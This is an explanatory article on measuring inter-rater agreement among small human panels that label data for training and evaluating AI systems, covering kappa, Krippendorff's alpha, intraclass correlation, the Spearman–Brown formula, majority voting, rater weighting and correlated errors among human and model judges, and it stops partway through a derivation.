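# Inter-rater agreement and the reliability of small human panels that give feedback to AI systems

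## Rater panels and how agreement is measured

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who judge the same thing independently reach the same judgment. Researchers developed measures of it in medical diagnosis, psychological testing and the coding of texts, where they need to know whether a score reflects the person or text being scored, or only the rater. Developers of AI systems have the same problem because they train and test their systems on human judgments of outputs, and often one to five people rate each item.

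A rater is anyone who judges an AI system's output (also called an annotator, labeler or coder). An item is what the rater judges, which can be one response, one conversation, or a pair of responses side by side. A panel is the set of raters whose judgments are combined into the label for one item.

### From judgments to training signal

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. It can then write fluently, but it also reproduces harmful or biased material from that text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the main method for improving its output. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps. First, raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as helpfulness. Second, if more than one rater judged the same output, the developers combine the judgments,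 for example by majority vote. Third, they fit a reward model, a second model that can score any output, including those no rater saw. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that score well.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this for a model called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors. A contractor saw one prompt with between four and nine responses and put the responses in order. An ordering of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so one sitting with nine responses yielded 36 of them, all from the same person. The reward model r takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, and its training minimizes, averaged over the comparisons,

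−log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The gap between two scores therefore corresponds to a probability. A gap of 0 means a rater is equally likely to pick either response, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance of picking the one with the higher score. In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. No human judges the answers in this step. Some related methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, so they depend just as much on the raters.

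Small panels are used in both training and evaluation. In training, the panel is often a single person. Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's judgment on most comparisons because of cost. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats this as still typical. It imitates ordinary RLHF data by randomly selecting one of the four judgments that the MultiPref dataset provides for each pair of responses.

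Some public datasets use several raters for each item. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked three raters to score each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They added two more raters when the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, for an average of 3.41 raters per response. For a larger successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgments per pair of responses and averaged the three that were closest together. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses 150 pairs of responses to compare a model before and after training, and takes the majority vote of three non-experts as the human verdict on each pair.

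### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same value. With three or more raters, it is the average over all pairs of raters. The InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Agreement can only be measured on items with more than one rater, and most comparisons had only one, so that figure must come from a smaller set that several contractors rated.

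The trouble with percent agreement is that it has no fixed zero. Two people who toss coins over a pair of responses will agree half the time. If they sort responses into "harmful" and "acceptable" and both say "acceptable" nearly always, they will agree nearly always, whether or not either of them reads a word. Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected by chance if the two raters each kept their own rate of using each category but assigned labels to items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level, and negative when agreement is below chance.

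Suppose that Ana and Ben each label the same 20 responses.

| | Ben: harmful | Ben: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: harmful | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Ana: acceptable | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Ana and Ben agree on 3 + 11 = 14 of the 20 responses, so the observed agreement pₒ is 0.70. Ana calls 35% of the responses harmful and Ben 25%. By chance, they would both say "harmful" on 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875 of the responses and both say "acceptable" on 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.4875, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.575. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.575)/(1 − 0.575) = 0.29.

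Kappa is easier to calculate when raters choose between two responses. The better response isn't tied to one side of the screen, so over many items each rater should pick each side about half the time. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3. Then pₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa reduces to 2pₒ − 1. Assuming ties don't affect the figures, the 73% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues quote as their round figure is a kappa of 0.46, and the 77.3% they found in a separate group of labelers is 0.55.

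The shortcut fails when one category dominates. If both raters use two categories equally often, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. If both raters call 90% of the items acceptable, pₑ rises to 0.82 and the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. This is one reason not to compare kappas from different tasks as if they were on the same scale.

Plain kappa also treats all disagreements equally, which makes little sense for scores, since 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. Weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the distance between the two scores, most often the squared distance. Nvidia reports this quadratic version for both of its datasets.

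### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha, named after Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the dataset, whichever items they belong to. For categories, two ratings disagree by 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For scores, the disagreement is the squared difference between them.

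Ana and Ben differ on 6 of 20 items, so Dₒ = 0.30. Their 40 labels include 12 "harmful" and 28 "acceptable". Two labels drawn from that pool differ with probability 2 × 12 × 28/(40 × 39) = 0.431, which is Dₑ. Alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.431 = 0.30, close to kappa's 0.29.

Alpha's main advantage over kappa is that it works with any number of raters, any kind of scale, and data in which not everybody rated every item. It should therefore suit crowdsourced data, but Wang and colleagues chose Cohen's kappa for HelpSteer2 because few of the roughly 1,000 raters judged a common set of items. This reason is slightly odd, since alpha can handle such gaps. The choice probably made little difference, because with so many people filling the "rater 1" and "rater 2" slots, both slots have about the same rating habits overall, and the two coefficients should be nearly equal.

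The choice of which ratings to include affects the result far more. For helpfulness in HelpSteer2, weighted kappa was 0.465 in the initial collection. It rose to 0.706 after Nvidia and its vendor clarified the guidelines, removed raters who seldom agreed with the others, and kept only the three ratings in closest agreement. It reached 0.791 after they also removed responses on which the remaining ratings differed by more than 2 points. By that stage, about half of all the ratings had been removed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. It treats the HelpSteer2 data as preference pairs with three to five raters each, so it seems to have counted judgments that the final release leaves out. HelpSteer3-Preference reports 0.890, again after keeping the three closest judgments and dropping items with wide splits. Coefficients calculated after such filtering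 measure how consistent the remaining labels are, but not how well three new raters would match the three whose ratings were kept.

### Agreement, correlation and the intraclass correlation

Correlation instead measures whether two raters put the items in the same order, regardless of how high or low each of them scores overall. Suppose rater A gives five responses the scores 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a seven-point scale, and rater B, who is stricter, gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Their correlation is exactly 1, even though they never give the same response the same score.

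B's strictness can distort a comparison when A and B score different responses. If both raters score every response, they pick the same winner in every pair. But if A scores only the third response and B only the fourth, both responses get a 5, even though one is better. In HelpSteer2, the same rater scores both responses to a prompt, one after the other. Wang and colleagues did this to get more calibrated scores, but it also removes the effect of a rater's general severity on the difference between the two scores.

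The intraclass correlation, or ICC, puts level and order into one framework. It splits the variance of the scores into three parts: I, real differences between items; R, differences between raters in how high they score on average; and E, everything left over. Then

ICC(2,1) = I / (I + R + E)

ICC(2,k) = I / (I + (R + E)/k)

The "2" refers to a design in which the same raters judge every item and represent a larger pool of possible raters. The second figure is the number of raters who contribute to each label. ICC(2,1) is therefore the reliability of one rater drawn from the pool. ICC(2,k) is the reliability of the average of k raters, meaning how well that average would match the average of another panel of k. Averaging shrinks the raters' share of the variance, so ICC(2,k) is higher than ICC(2,1) whenever the ICC lies between 0 and 1. A third version, ICC(3,1) = I / (I + E), leaves out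 R and measures only consistency.

In the five-response example I is 2.5, R is 0.5 and E is 0. The same ten scores then give all of the following:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.19 |
| Cohen's kappa, quadratic weights | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.80 |
| ICC(2,1), absolute agreement | 0.83 |
| ICC(2,2), average of both raters | 0.91 |
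| ICC(3,1), consistency | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing all the single-score versions and comparing them. If the versions are nearly equal, the raters have no meaningful difference in level. If consistency is higher than absolute agreement, as it is for the strict rater B, the raters do differ in level. The comparison requires raters to score the same items. When each item has a different small group of raters, as in most crowdsourced data, R and E cannot be separated.

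Confusing ICC(2,1), the reliability of a single rater, with ICC(2,k), the reliability of the average of k raters, can make weak ratings look highly reliable. *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment* reports an ICC(2,1) of 0.31 for one group of 265 people who rated the accuracy of six objects. It also reports an averaged ICC(3,k) of 0.99, and its variance figures give 0.99 for ICC(2,k) too. Both 0.31 and 0.99 are correct, because the average of 265 people is extremely stable even though any one of them is a poor guide. For a developer who trains on one judgment per item, the relevant figure is 0.31. A developer who averages three raters needs ICC(2,k) with k = 3, not k = 265.

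An ICC of 0.8 means little on its own. Koo and Li recommend also reporting the statistical model, whether the ICC is for single or average ratings, whether it measures agreement or consistency, and a confidence interval. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses their guidance to grade its sources. In *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018) found no consensus on the right formula even for giving the same people the same questionnaire twice.

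### How high is high enough

Several sets of thresholds circulate, and papers cite them as if they were standards. They disagree about InstructGPT's 0.46.

| Proposed by | For | Bands | Verdict on 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch (1977) | kappa | below 0 no agreement; up to 0.20 slight; 0.21–0.40 fair; 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 substantial; above that almost perfect | moderate |
| Cicchetti (1994) | kappa, ICC | below 0.40 poor; 0.40–0.59 fair; 0.60–0.74 good; 0.75 and up excellent | fair |
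| Koo and Li (2016) | ICC | below 0.50 poor; 0.50–0.75 moderate; 0.75–0.90 good; above 0.90 excellent | poor |
| Krippendorff | alpha | 0.800 and up reliable; 0.667–0.800 for tentative conclusions only; below 0.667 discard | discard |

These cut-offs are conventions. Landis and Koch based theirs on their own opinion and offered no evidence. Krippendorff set a high minimum because he had in mind researchers who draw conclusions directly from the coded data, and he tied that minimum to the consequences of being wrong. Kappa also depends on the number of categories and how evenly the raters use them, so no single cut-off suits every task.

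A coefficient computed from only 20 items is an imprecise estimate. For Ana and Ben's coefficient of 0.29, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.77, which ranges from worse than chance to "substantial" agreement.

### Reliability and validity

All of these coefficients measure reliability, which is whether an item would get the same label if other raters judged it or the same rater judged it again. People are less consistent with their own earlier judgments than one might assume. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons between two chatbot answers that they had made three days earlier. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. The sample was small, and the task was personal,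 since participants chose the answer they would like to receive. Still, they matched their own earlier choices slightly less often than OpenAI's contractors matched one another.

A label is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and it can be reliable without being valid. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third something the user can act on. A rater who always reads it as "informative" will pass any repeat test. Three such raters on one panel would agree closely, but if the developers wanted emotional support, the raters' labels would be wrong and kappa would not show it. Detecting the error requires asking the raters how they understood the question, or checking statistically whether the same items work differently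 in different groups.

Inconsistency among raters can also bias the results in one direction instead of cancelling out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

High agreement isn't always desirable. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may answer as the designers would, supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system behaves. If raters stand in for the designers or report on a fact, they should converge on the same answer, and a low coefficient means that at least one of them is getting it wrong. If they speak for a population that is itself divided, Coyne sees no reason to expect convergence and advises against using agreement coefficients to validate the labels. A kappa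 of 0.46 might then accurately reflect the division in the population.

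## The view that more raters average out error

A kappa of 0.46 can also arise when all the raters are aiming at the same answer and often miss it. On this view, each item has one true value, and each rater reports that value plus some error. Some ratings are too high and others too low, so the errors cancel when averaged across many raters.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from people who disagree with themselves, like the participants who repeated only 68% of their chatbot choices three days later. Their values probably hadn't changed. More likely they were hurried, or the two answers were nearly equal. If one person's judgments vary this much, much of the variation between people may have the same causes. Researchers can also test the view, because it yields exact predictions of how fast errors should cancel as raters are added.

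### The Spearman–Brown formula

We can write a rating as x = t + e, where t is the item's true score, which varies across items with variance I, and e is the rater's error, with variance V. V includes both the R and the E of the intraclass correlation, since a rater's severity is also an error. We assume that the errors average zero and are independent of the true scores and of one another.

The ratings of one rater have variance I + V. Two raters have only t in common, so their covariance is I and their correlation, the single-rater reliability, is ρ₁ = I/(I + V). Now average k raters. The true score stays the same. The sum of k independent errors has variance kV, and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves V/k. The averages of two such panels therefore correlate at

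ρₖ = I / (I + V/k)

Dividing top and bottom by I + V and multiplying both by k gives the formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

| Single-rater reliability | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 30 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

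Solving for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a chosen panel reliability ρₖ: k = ρₖ(1 − ρ₁)/(ρ₁(1 − ρₖ)). To reach 0.8, a developer needs 3 raters if the single-rater reliability ρ₁ is 0.6, 10 if it is 0.3 and 36 if it is 0.1.

Researchers still plan data collection this way. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawing by language models, uses the formula to set the number of ratings per drawing. It takes its goal from an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings, where one rater's judgment of creativity had a reliability of 0.39 and the average of eight had 0.84. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting ratings of words, recommends starting with 12 raters and, if their reliability is below 0.8, using the formula to calculate how many more to recruit. The guide's worked example contains an arithmetic error. For a reliability of 0.6 with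 12 raters, it recommends 8 more, which would only raise the reliability to 0.71. Reaching 0.8 requires 0.8 × 0.4/(0.6 × 0.2) = 2.67 times as many raters, which is 32 in all, or 20 more.

### Which reliability to report

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula against real panels. They used WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs used to test whether a program can tell how similar two words are. In the original dataset, 13 people scored every pair from 1 to 10. Wong and Paritosh repeated the collection twice with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gathered 13 ratings per pair each time.

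They then drew k ratings per pair from each replication, averaged them, and computed Krippendorff's alpha between the two sets of averages. Alpha rose from 0.574 with one rater to 0.940 with thirteen. From the single-rater value, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.946 for thirteen raters, so the errors cancelled almost exactly as fast as independent errors should. An estimate from only two ratings per pair also predicted the whole curve well. For the original data, they calculated 0.590 for one rater and 0.950 for the average of all thirteen.

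Under Krippendorff's cut-offs, a researcher should discard data with a reliability of 0.574 and can rely on data with 0.940. Wong and Paritosh argue that the higher figure, which they call k-rater reliability, is the right one for WordSim because everyone who uses it as a benchmark uses only the averages. They object that many papers publish averaged labels but report the reliability of single ratings, which makes the data look less reliable than they are. They would still report both figures, because the single-rater figure describes the labeling process, and a low value may point to poor guidelines that extra raters would only hide. They leave open whether the usual cut-offs should apply to averaged ratings.

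Their 0.940 compares two samples from one pool of workers, so it leaves open how well the average of a different group would match.

### Majority votes

For a choice between two responses, developers usually take a majority vote. Wong and Paritosh knew of no general formula for the reliability of a majority, but the calculation is short under stronger assumptions. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that every rater picks it with the same probability p, and that the raters err independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

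A = p² + (1 − p)², so p = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

For a balanced two-way choice, kappa is 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate. The InstructGPT contractors agreed 73% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.46. If p is the chance that a contractor is right, solving (2p − 1)² = 0.46 gives p = 0.84, so at that kappa each contractor would be right about 84% of the time. The equation also has the solution p = 0.16, because raters who are usually wrong agree with one another just as often, and only outside knowledge can rule it out.

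A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.93

The same calculation for five raters gives an accuracy of 0.97. As the panel grows from one rater to three to five, the error rate falls from 16% to 7% to 3%, and the kappa between two independent panels of the same size rises from 0.46 to 0.74 to 0.88.

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. *Jury theorems*, a survey of his theorem and its successors, separates two claims: larger groups are more likely to choose correctly than smaller ones, and the probability of a correct choice approaches certainty as the group grows. Both claims depend on voters being sufficiently independent and competent.

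The estimate that a majority of three raters is right 93% of the time depends on the assumption that every comparison is equally hard. Suppose instead that on 46% of comparisons the better response is obvious and everyone picks it, while on the other 54% everyone guesses. Two raters then agree on 46% + 27% = 73% of comparisons, exactly as before. But each rater is right only 73% of the time, and so is a majority of three, five or a hundred, because adding raters doesn't help when they are all guessing. With three raters per item, both cases produce the same share of unanimous votes, 59.5%. With five, the cases can be distinguished, because about 18% of comparisons should end in a 3–2 split if all are equally hard, against 34% if more than half are guesses. Real comparisons presumably fall somewhere in between, so 93% is an optimistic estimate.

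### Crowds against experts

If errors cancel, several careless amateurs should be able to replace one careful expert. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* on five language tasks that already had expert labels. They bought ten labels per item on Mechanical Turk and paid $25.82 for all 21,690.

In one task, workers scored 100 headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions, and also for how positive or negative they were overall. Snow and colleagues measured how well an expert's scores correlated with the average of the other five experts' scores, and then how many workers' scores they had to average to match that correlation. They needed four workers on average, but only two for anger, disgust and sadness, seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten workers reached a correlation of only 0.689, against 0.711 for one expert, a gap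 small enough that a few more workers might have closed it.

Majority votes did well on tasks with clearer answers. When workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, the majority of ten matched the expert labels 89.7% of the time, while experts in earlier work had agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of such items. In another task, workers chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages, and the majority differed from the expert label only once. The expert label for that passage, which was about the Egyptian president's plans to visit Libya, wrongly identified him as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers disagreed with it.

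Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to detect emotions. For five of the seven scores, the program did better when trained on one worker's label per headline than on one expert's labels. They suspect this is because each expert has a consistent bias, which the program learns, whereas labels from many workers mix many biases. If so, dividing the items among many people can average out some error even when only one person labels each item.

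These results support the view, within limits. Answers were always measured against those of other experts, so the results could show only that the crowd came close to expert opinion. They also compared several workers with a single expert, and a panel of experts would presumably have improved with size too.

### Weighting raters by their accuracy

A simple majority gives a careless rater the same vote as a careful one. If a rater's accuracy p is known, the best weight for their vote, again assuming independent errors, is log(p/(1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% gets 0.41, so one 90% rater outvotes five 60% raters. A rater at chance gets zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. Snow and colleagues used a fuller version, in which each worker has separate error rates for "yes" and "no" items. They estimated these rates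 from items with expert labels, and accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on a task about the order of events.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the right answers, as is often the case. They were working on patient records, where several doctors may record different answers for the same patient. The procedure starts from a rough guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote. It compares each rater's labels with those guesses to build a table of how often that rater uses each label for each true category. It then uses the tables to recompute the probability of every answer, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

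Taking into account how accurate each rater is and how common each category is can overturn a majority vote. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two mediocre raters label an item 1, and a better rater labels it 2.

| | Says 1 when the truth is 1 | Says 1 when the truth is 2 | Vote |
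|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Rater B | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Rater C | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2 |

Category 1 has a weight of 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and category 2 has 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability of category 1 is therefore 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768) = 11%, although two of the three raters chose it. Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to label word meanings, with up to 25 crowdsourced labels per item. They got confident labels for most items, even for words on which trained raters had shown low agreement.

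*Measuring the reliability of clinical data* points out that the method needs at least three raters. When two raters sort items into two categories, their answers form four combinations, and the shares of those combinations give three independent numbers. That is too few to estimate the five unknowns, which are two error rates for each rater and the true share of one category. With three raters, there are seven numbers and seven unknowns. The raters must also judge enough items for their error rates to be estimated, which is a problem in crowdsourced data where many people judge only a handful.

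Above all, the raters' errors must be independent. Torrance (1994) found that when some raters make the same mistakes, methods that weight raters by their estimated error rates underestimate the error rates of those raters and overestimate the error rates of anyone who errs independently. Raters who share a mistake agree with one another, so the methods give them more weight.

### What correlated raters are worth

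Suppose that each rater's error has variance V and that any two raters' errors correlate at r. The variance of the average error is then

[kV + k(k − 1)rV]/k² = V(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

A panel of m independent raters would have V/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same result for yes-or-no votes. As the number of raters, k, grows, the equivalent number of independent raters, m, approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. At r = 0.1, five raters are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than 10. At r = 0.3, five raters are equivalent to 2.3, and the limit is 3.3.

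The most detailed measurements come from panels of language models, which some developers use in place of human raters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already labeled each item, and Kohli took their majority as the right answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models with equally correlated errors could raise that number only to about 2.6. The nine models' majority was right on 72.0% of items, while nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

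Better weighting barely helped. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on these items, slightly below the simple majority, and gained only 0.8 points on the dataset where it helped most. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used a panel of 32 models on items from the same collection and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. The number rose to between 2.3 and 3.75 when the paper measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human answers instead of the majority answer. A panel's effective size therefore depends on what its members are supposed to get right.

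People seem to do better, although there is less evidence. Kohli drew ten human labels per item and estimated that they were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters, which implies error correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. This estimate is probably too favorable, because Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of the same hundred people who supplied the labels, so any mistake that most of them made counted as correct.

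It is also easy to mistakenly use the correlation between judges' scores in the formula instead of the correlation between their errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) appears to do this. It reports a mean correlation of 0.49 between 13 model judges on HelpSteer2 and concludes that they are worth at most 2.0 independent judges. But scores correlate partly because the judges are right. Thirteen perfect judges would have a correlation of 1, so the formula would count them as one judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids the problem by calculating the correlation separately for items with the same true answer.

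### Errors that every rater shares

When raters share errors, Spearman–Brown instead overstates the panel's accuracy, because it counts everything the raters have in common as true score, including their shared misconceptions. Suppose that 30% of the variance in ratings comes from real differences in quality, 10% from an error shared by the whole pool, such as mistaking longer answers for better ones, and 60% from each rater's own error. The errors then correlate at 0.1/0.7 = 0.14, so a panel of any size is no more accurate than seven raters with independent errors.

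| Raters | Reliability | Correlation with true quality | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 5.8 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.87 | 7.0 |

A developer who sees only the ratings can calculate the reliability column but not the column beside it. WordSim's 0.940 has the same limitation. The close fit to Spearman–Brown shows the workers' private errors were independent, but does not rule out an error they all shared. Finding a shared error requires a check from outside the pool, such as items with known answers.

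When raters tend to make the same mistake, adding more of them can make a majority vote less accurate. If raters are right only 40% of the time on a certain kind of item, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect invented references, three language models judged 80 invented references and 52 real papers that the benchmark had originally mislabeled as invented. Their majority was right on 97.5% of the invented references but only 32.7% of the real papers, so a vote would have restored most of the original mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter report shared errors among human raters too, in a collection of names that one of them helped to build. Raters tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, so they agreed on wrong labels more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

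## The view that a few trained raters are enough

Developers who collect one judgment per comparison can't average out rater errors, so they try to prevent them. They test applicants, give the successful ones guidelines and practice, answer their questions, and then rely on each to judge alone.

A few trained raters can be as accurate as a larger untrained panel. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If training raises a rater's accuracy from 80% to 90%, one trained rater is as accurate as that majority, and the developer can use the other two judgments on new comparisons. Training can also remove an error that the whole pool shares, such as mistaking longer answers for better ones, which averaging can't do.

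Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, make the methodological case for this view. They call disagreement noise when it comes from inattention, fatigue or unclear instructions. To reduce it, they recommend practice rounds with a researcher available, short sessions, and a pilot study in which the researchers check whether clearer instructions would have resolved the disagreements. But they apply this fully only to tasks with one right answer, such as counting the words in a document. When raters must draw on their own beliefs, for instance to identify sexist language, Kraus and Kroll expect some disagreement to remain after good training and would keep it.

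### What developers did from 2019 to 2022

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, left quality control to the labeling company Scale AI. Freelance raters chose the most positive of four story continuations or the best of four summaries. To check their work, Scale had a few trusted raters label many items and kept those on which several of them agreed. It mixed these items into the freelancers' work and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. For 5% of the queries, five raters answered the same query so that the researchers could measure agreement.

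For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the researchers managed the raters directly. Before writing instructions, they compared many summaries and discussed disagreements with a few raters. New raters received paid training, which sometimes showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They then discussed hard cases with raters in office hours and video calls, and continued to dismiss the weakest performers. Most comparisons went to a single rater, but 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool.

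Ouyang and colleagues tested applicants for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful outputs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the researchers also favored applicants whose labels agreed with their own.

Anthropic did much less to instruct and check its raters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They spot-checked the workers' writing, on the theory that good writers would be good judges, but did not filter anyone for agreement. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking, though at one stage about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data.

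The table gives the published agreement rates, with kappa in brackets. The conversion again assumes balanced choices, so chance agreement is 25% with four options and 50% with two.

| | Options | Two raters | Rater and researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, story continuations | 4 | 38% (0.17) | 44% (0.25) | 62% (0.49) |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 4 | 46% (0.28) | 38% (0.17) | 61% (0.48) |
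| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 2 | 72% (0.44) | 73–77% (0.46–0.54) | 73% (0.46) |
| Ouyang and colleagues, screened raters | 2 | 72.6% (0.45) | | |
| Ouyang and colleagues, unscreened raters | 2 | 77.3% (0.55) | | |
| Bai and colleagues, conversations | 2 | | 63% (0.26) | |

The main text of Ziegler and colleagues' paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and raters, and the survey repeats this. The appendix, which breaks down all three kinds of pair, gives the same figures as the agreement between raters, and the table follows the appendix.

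Percentages alone would be misleading here, because agreement between two researchers rose from 62% in 2019 to 73% in 2020 while kappa went from 0.49 to 0.46. The larger change was in agreement between raters and researchers. On summaries, their kappa rose from 0.17 to at least 0.46 once the researchers trained the raters themselves. Some of that rise may come from the change in format, since choosing between two summaries is easier than choosing among four.

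Extra raters still helped after training, however. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. This is almost exactly the rise expected if raters make errors independently. If all comparisons are equally hard, a rater and a researcher who agree 72% of the time are each right about 83% of the time. A majority of three such raters would be right 92% of the time and agree with a researcher on 78% of comparisons. The researchers knew that more raters would give more reliable labels, but they usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons.

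The researchers agreed with each other on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. This is the highest figure in the record, but it isn't comparable to the others, because two people who have discussed a case no longer judge it independently. Calibration doesn't guarantee agreement either, since calibrated psychiatrists have still disagreed.

### Careless raters and raters who think differently

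Screening can raise agreement in two ways, but only one removes error. Suppose 100 people apply to compare pairs of responses, and a developer tests them on pairs the researchers have already judged. Sixty applicants match the researchers every time, and forty match them 70% of the time. The developer hires the sixty, who therefore agree with one another perfectly.

The forty may have been careless, knowing which response was better but independently clicking on the wrong one 30% of the time. Two of them would then agree with each other on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the items. Or they may have been careful but valued warmth where the researchers valued detail, with the two standards favoring different responses on 30% of the items. In that case the forty would always agree with one another. The hired raters agree perfectly in both cases, although the developer has removed error in the first and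 a minority's standard in the second.

A developer can distinguish these cases by measuring how often the rejected applicants agree with one another, but not by measuring how often applicants agree with the researchers. If every applicant took the same test, the developer already has the data.

Ziegler and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of this check. Let each person's score be the kappa between their choices and the right answers. If everyone is aiming at the same answers, errs independently, spreads their mistakes evenly over the wrong options and finds the same items hard, the kappa between any two people is the product of their scores. The kappa between a rater and an author should therefore be

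√(kappa between two raters × kappa between two authors)

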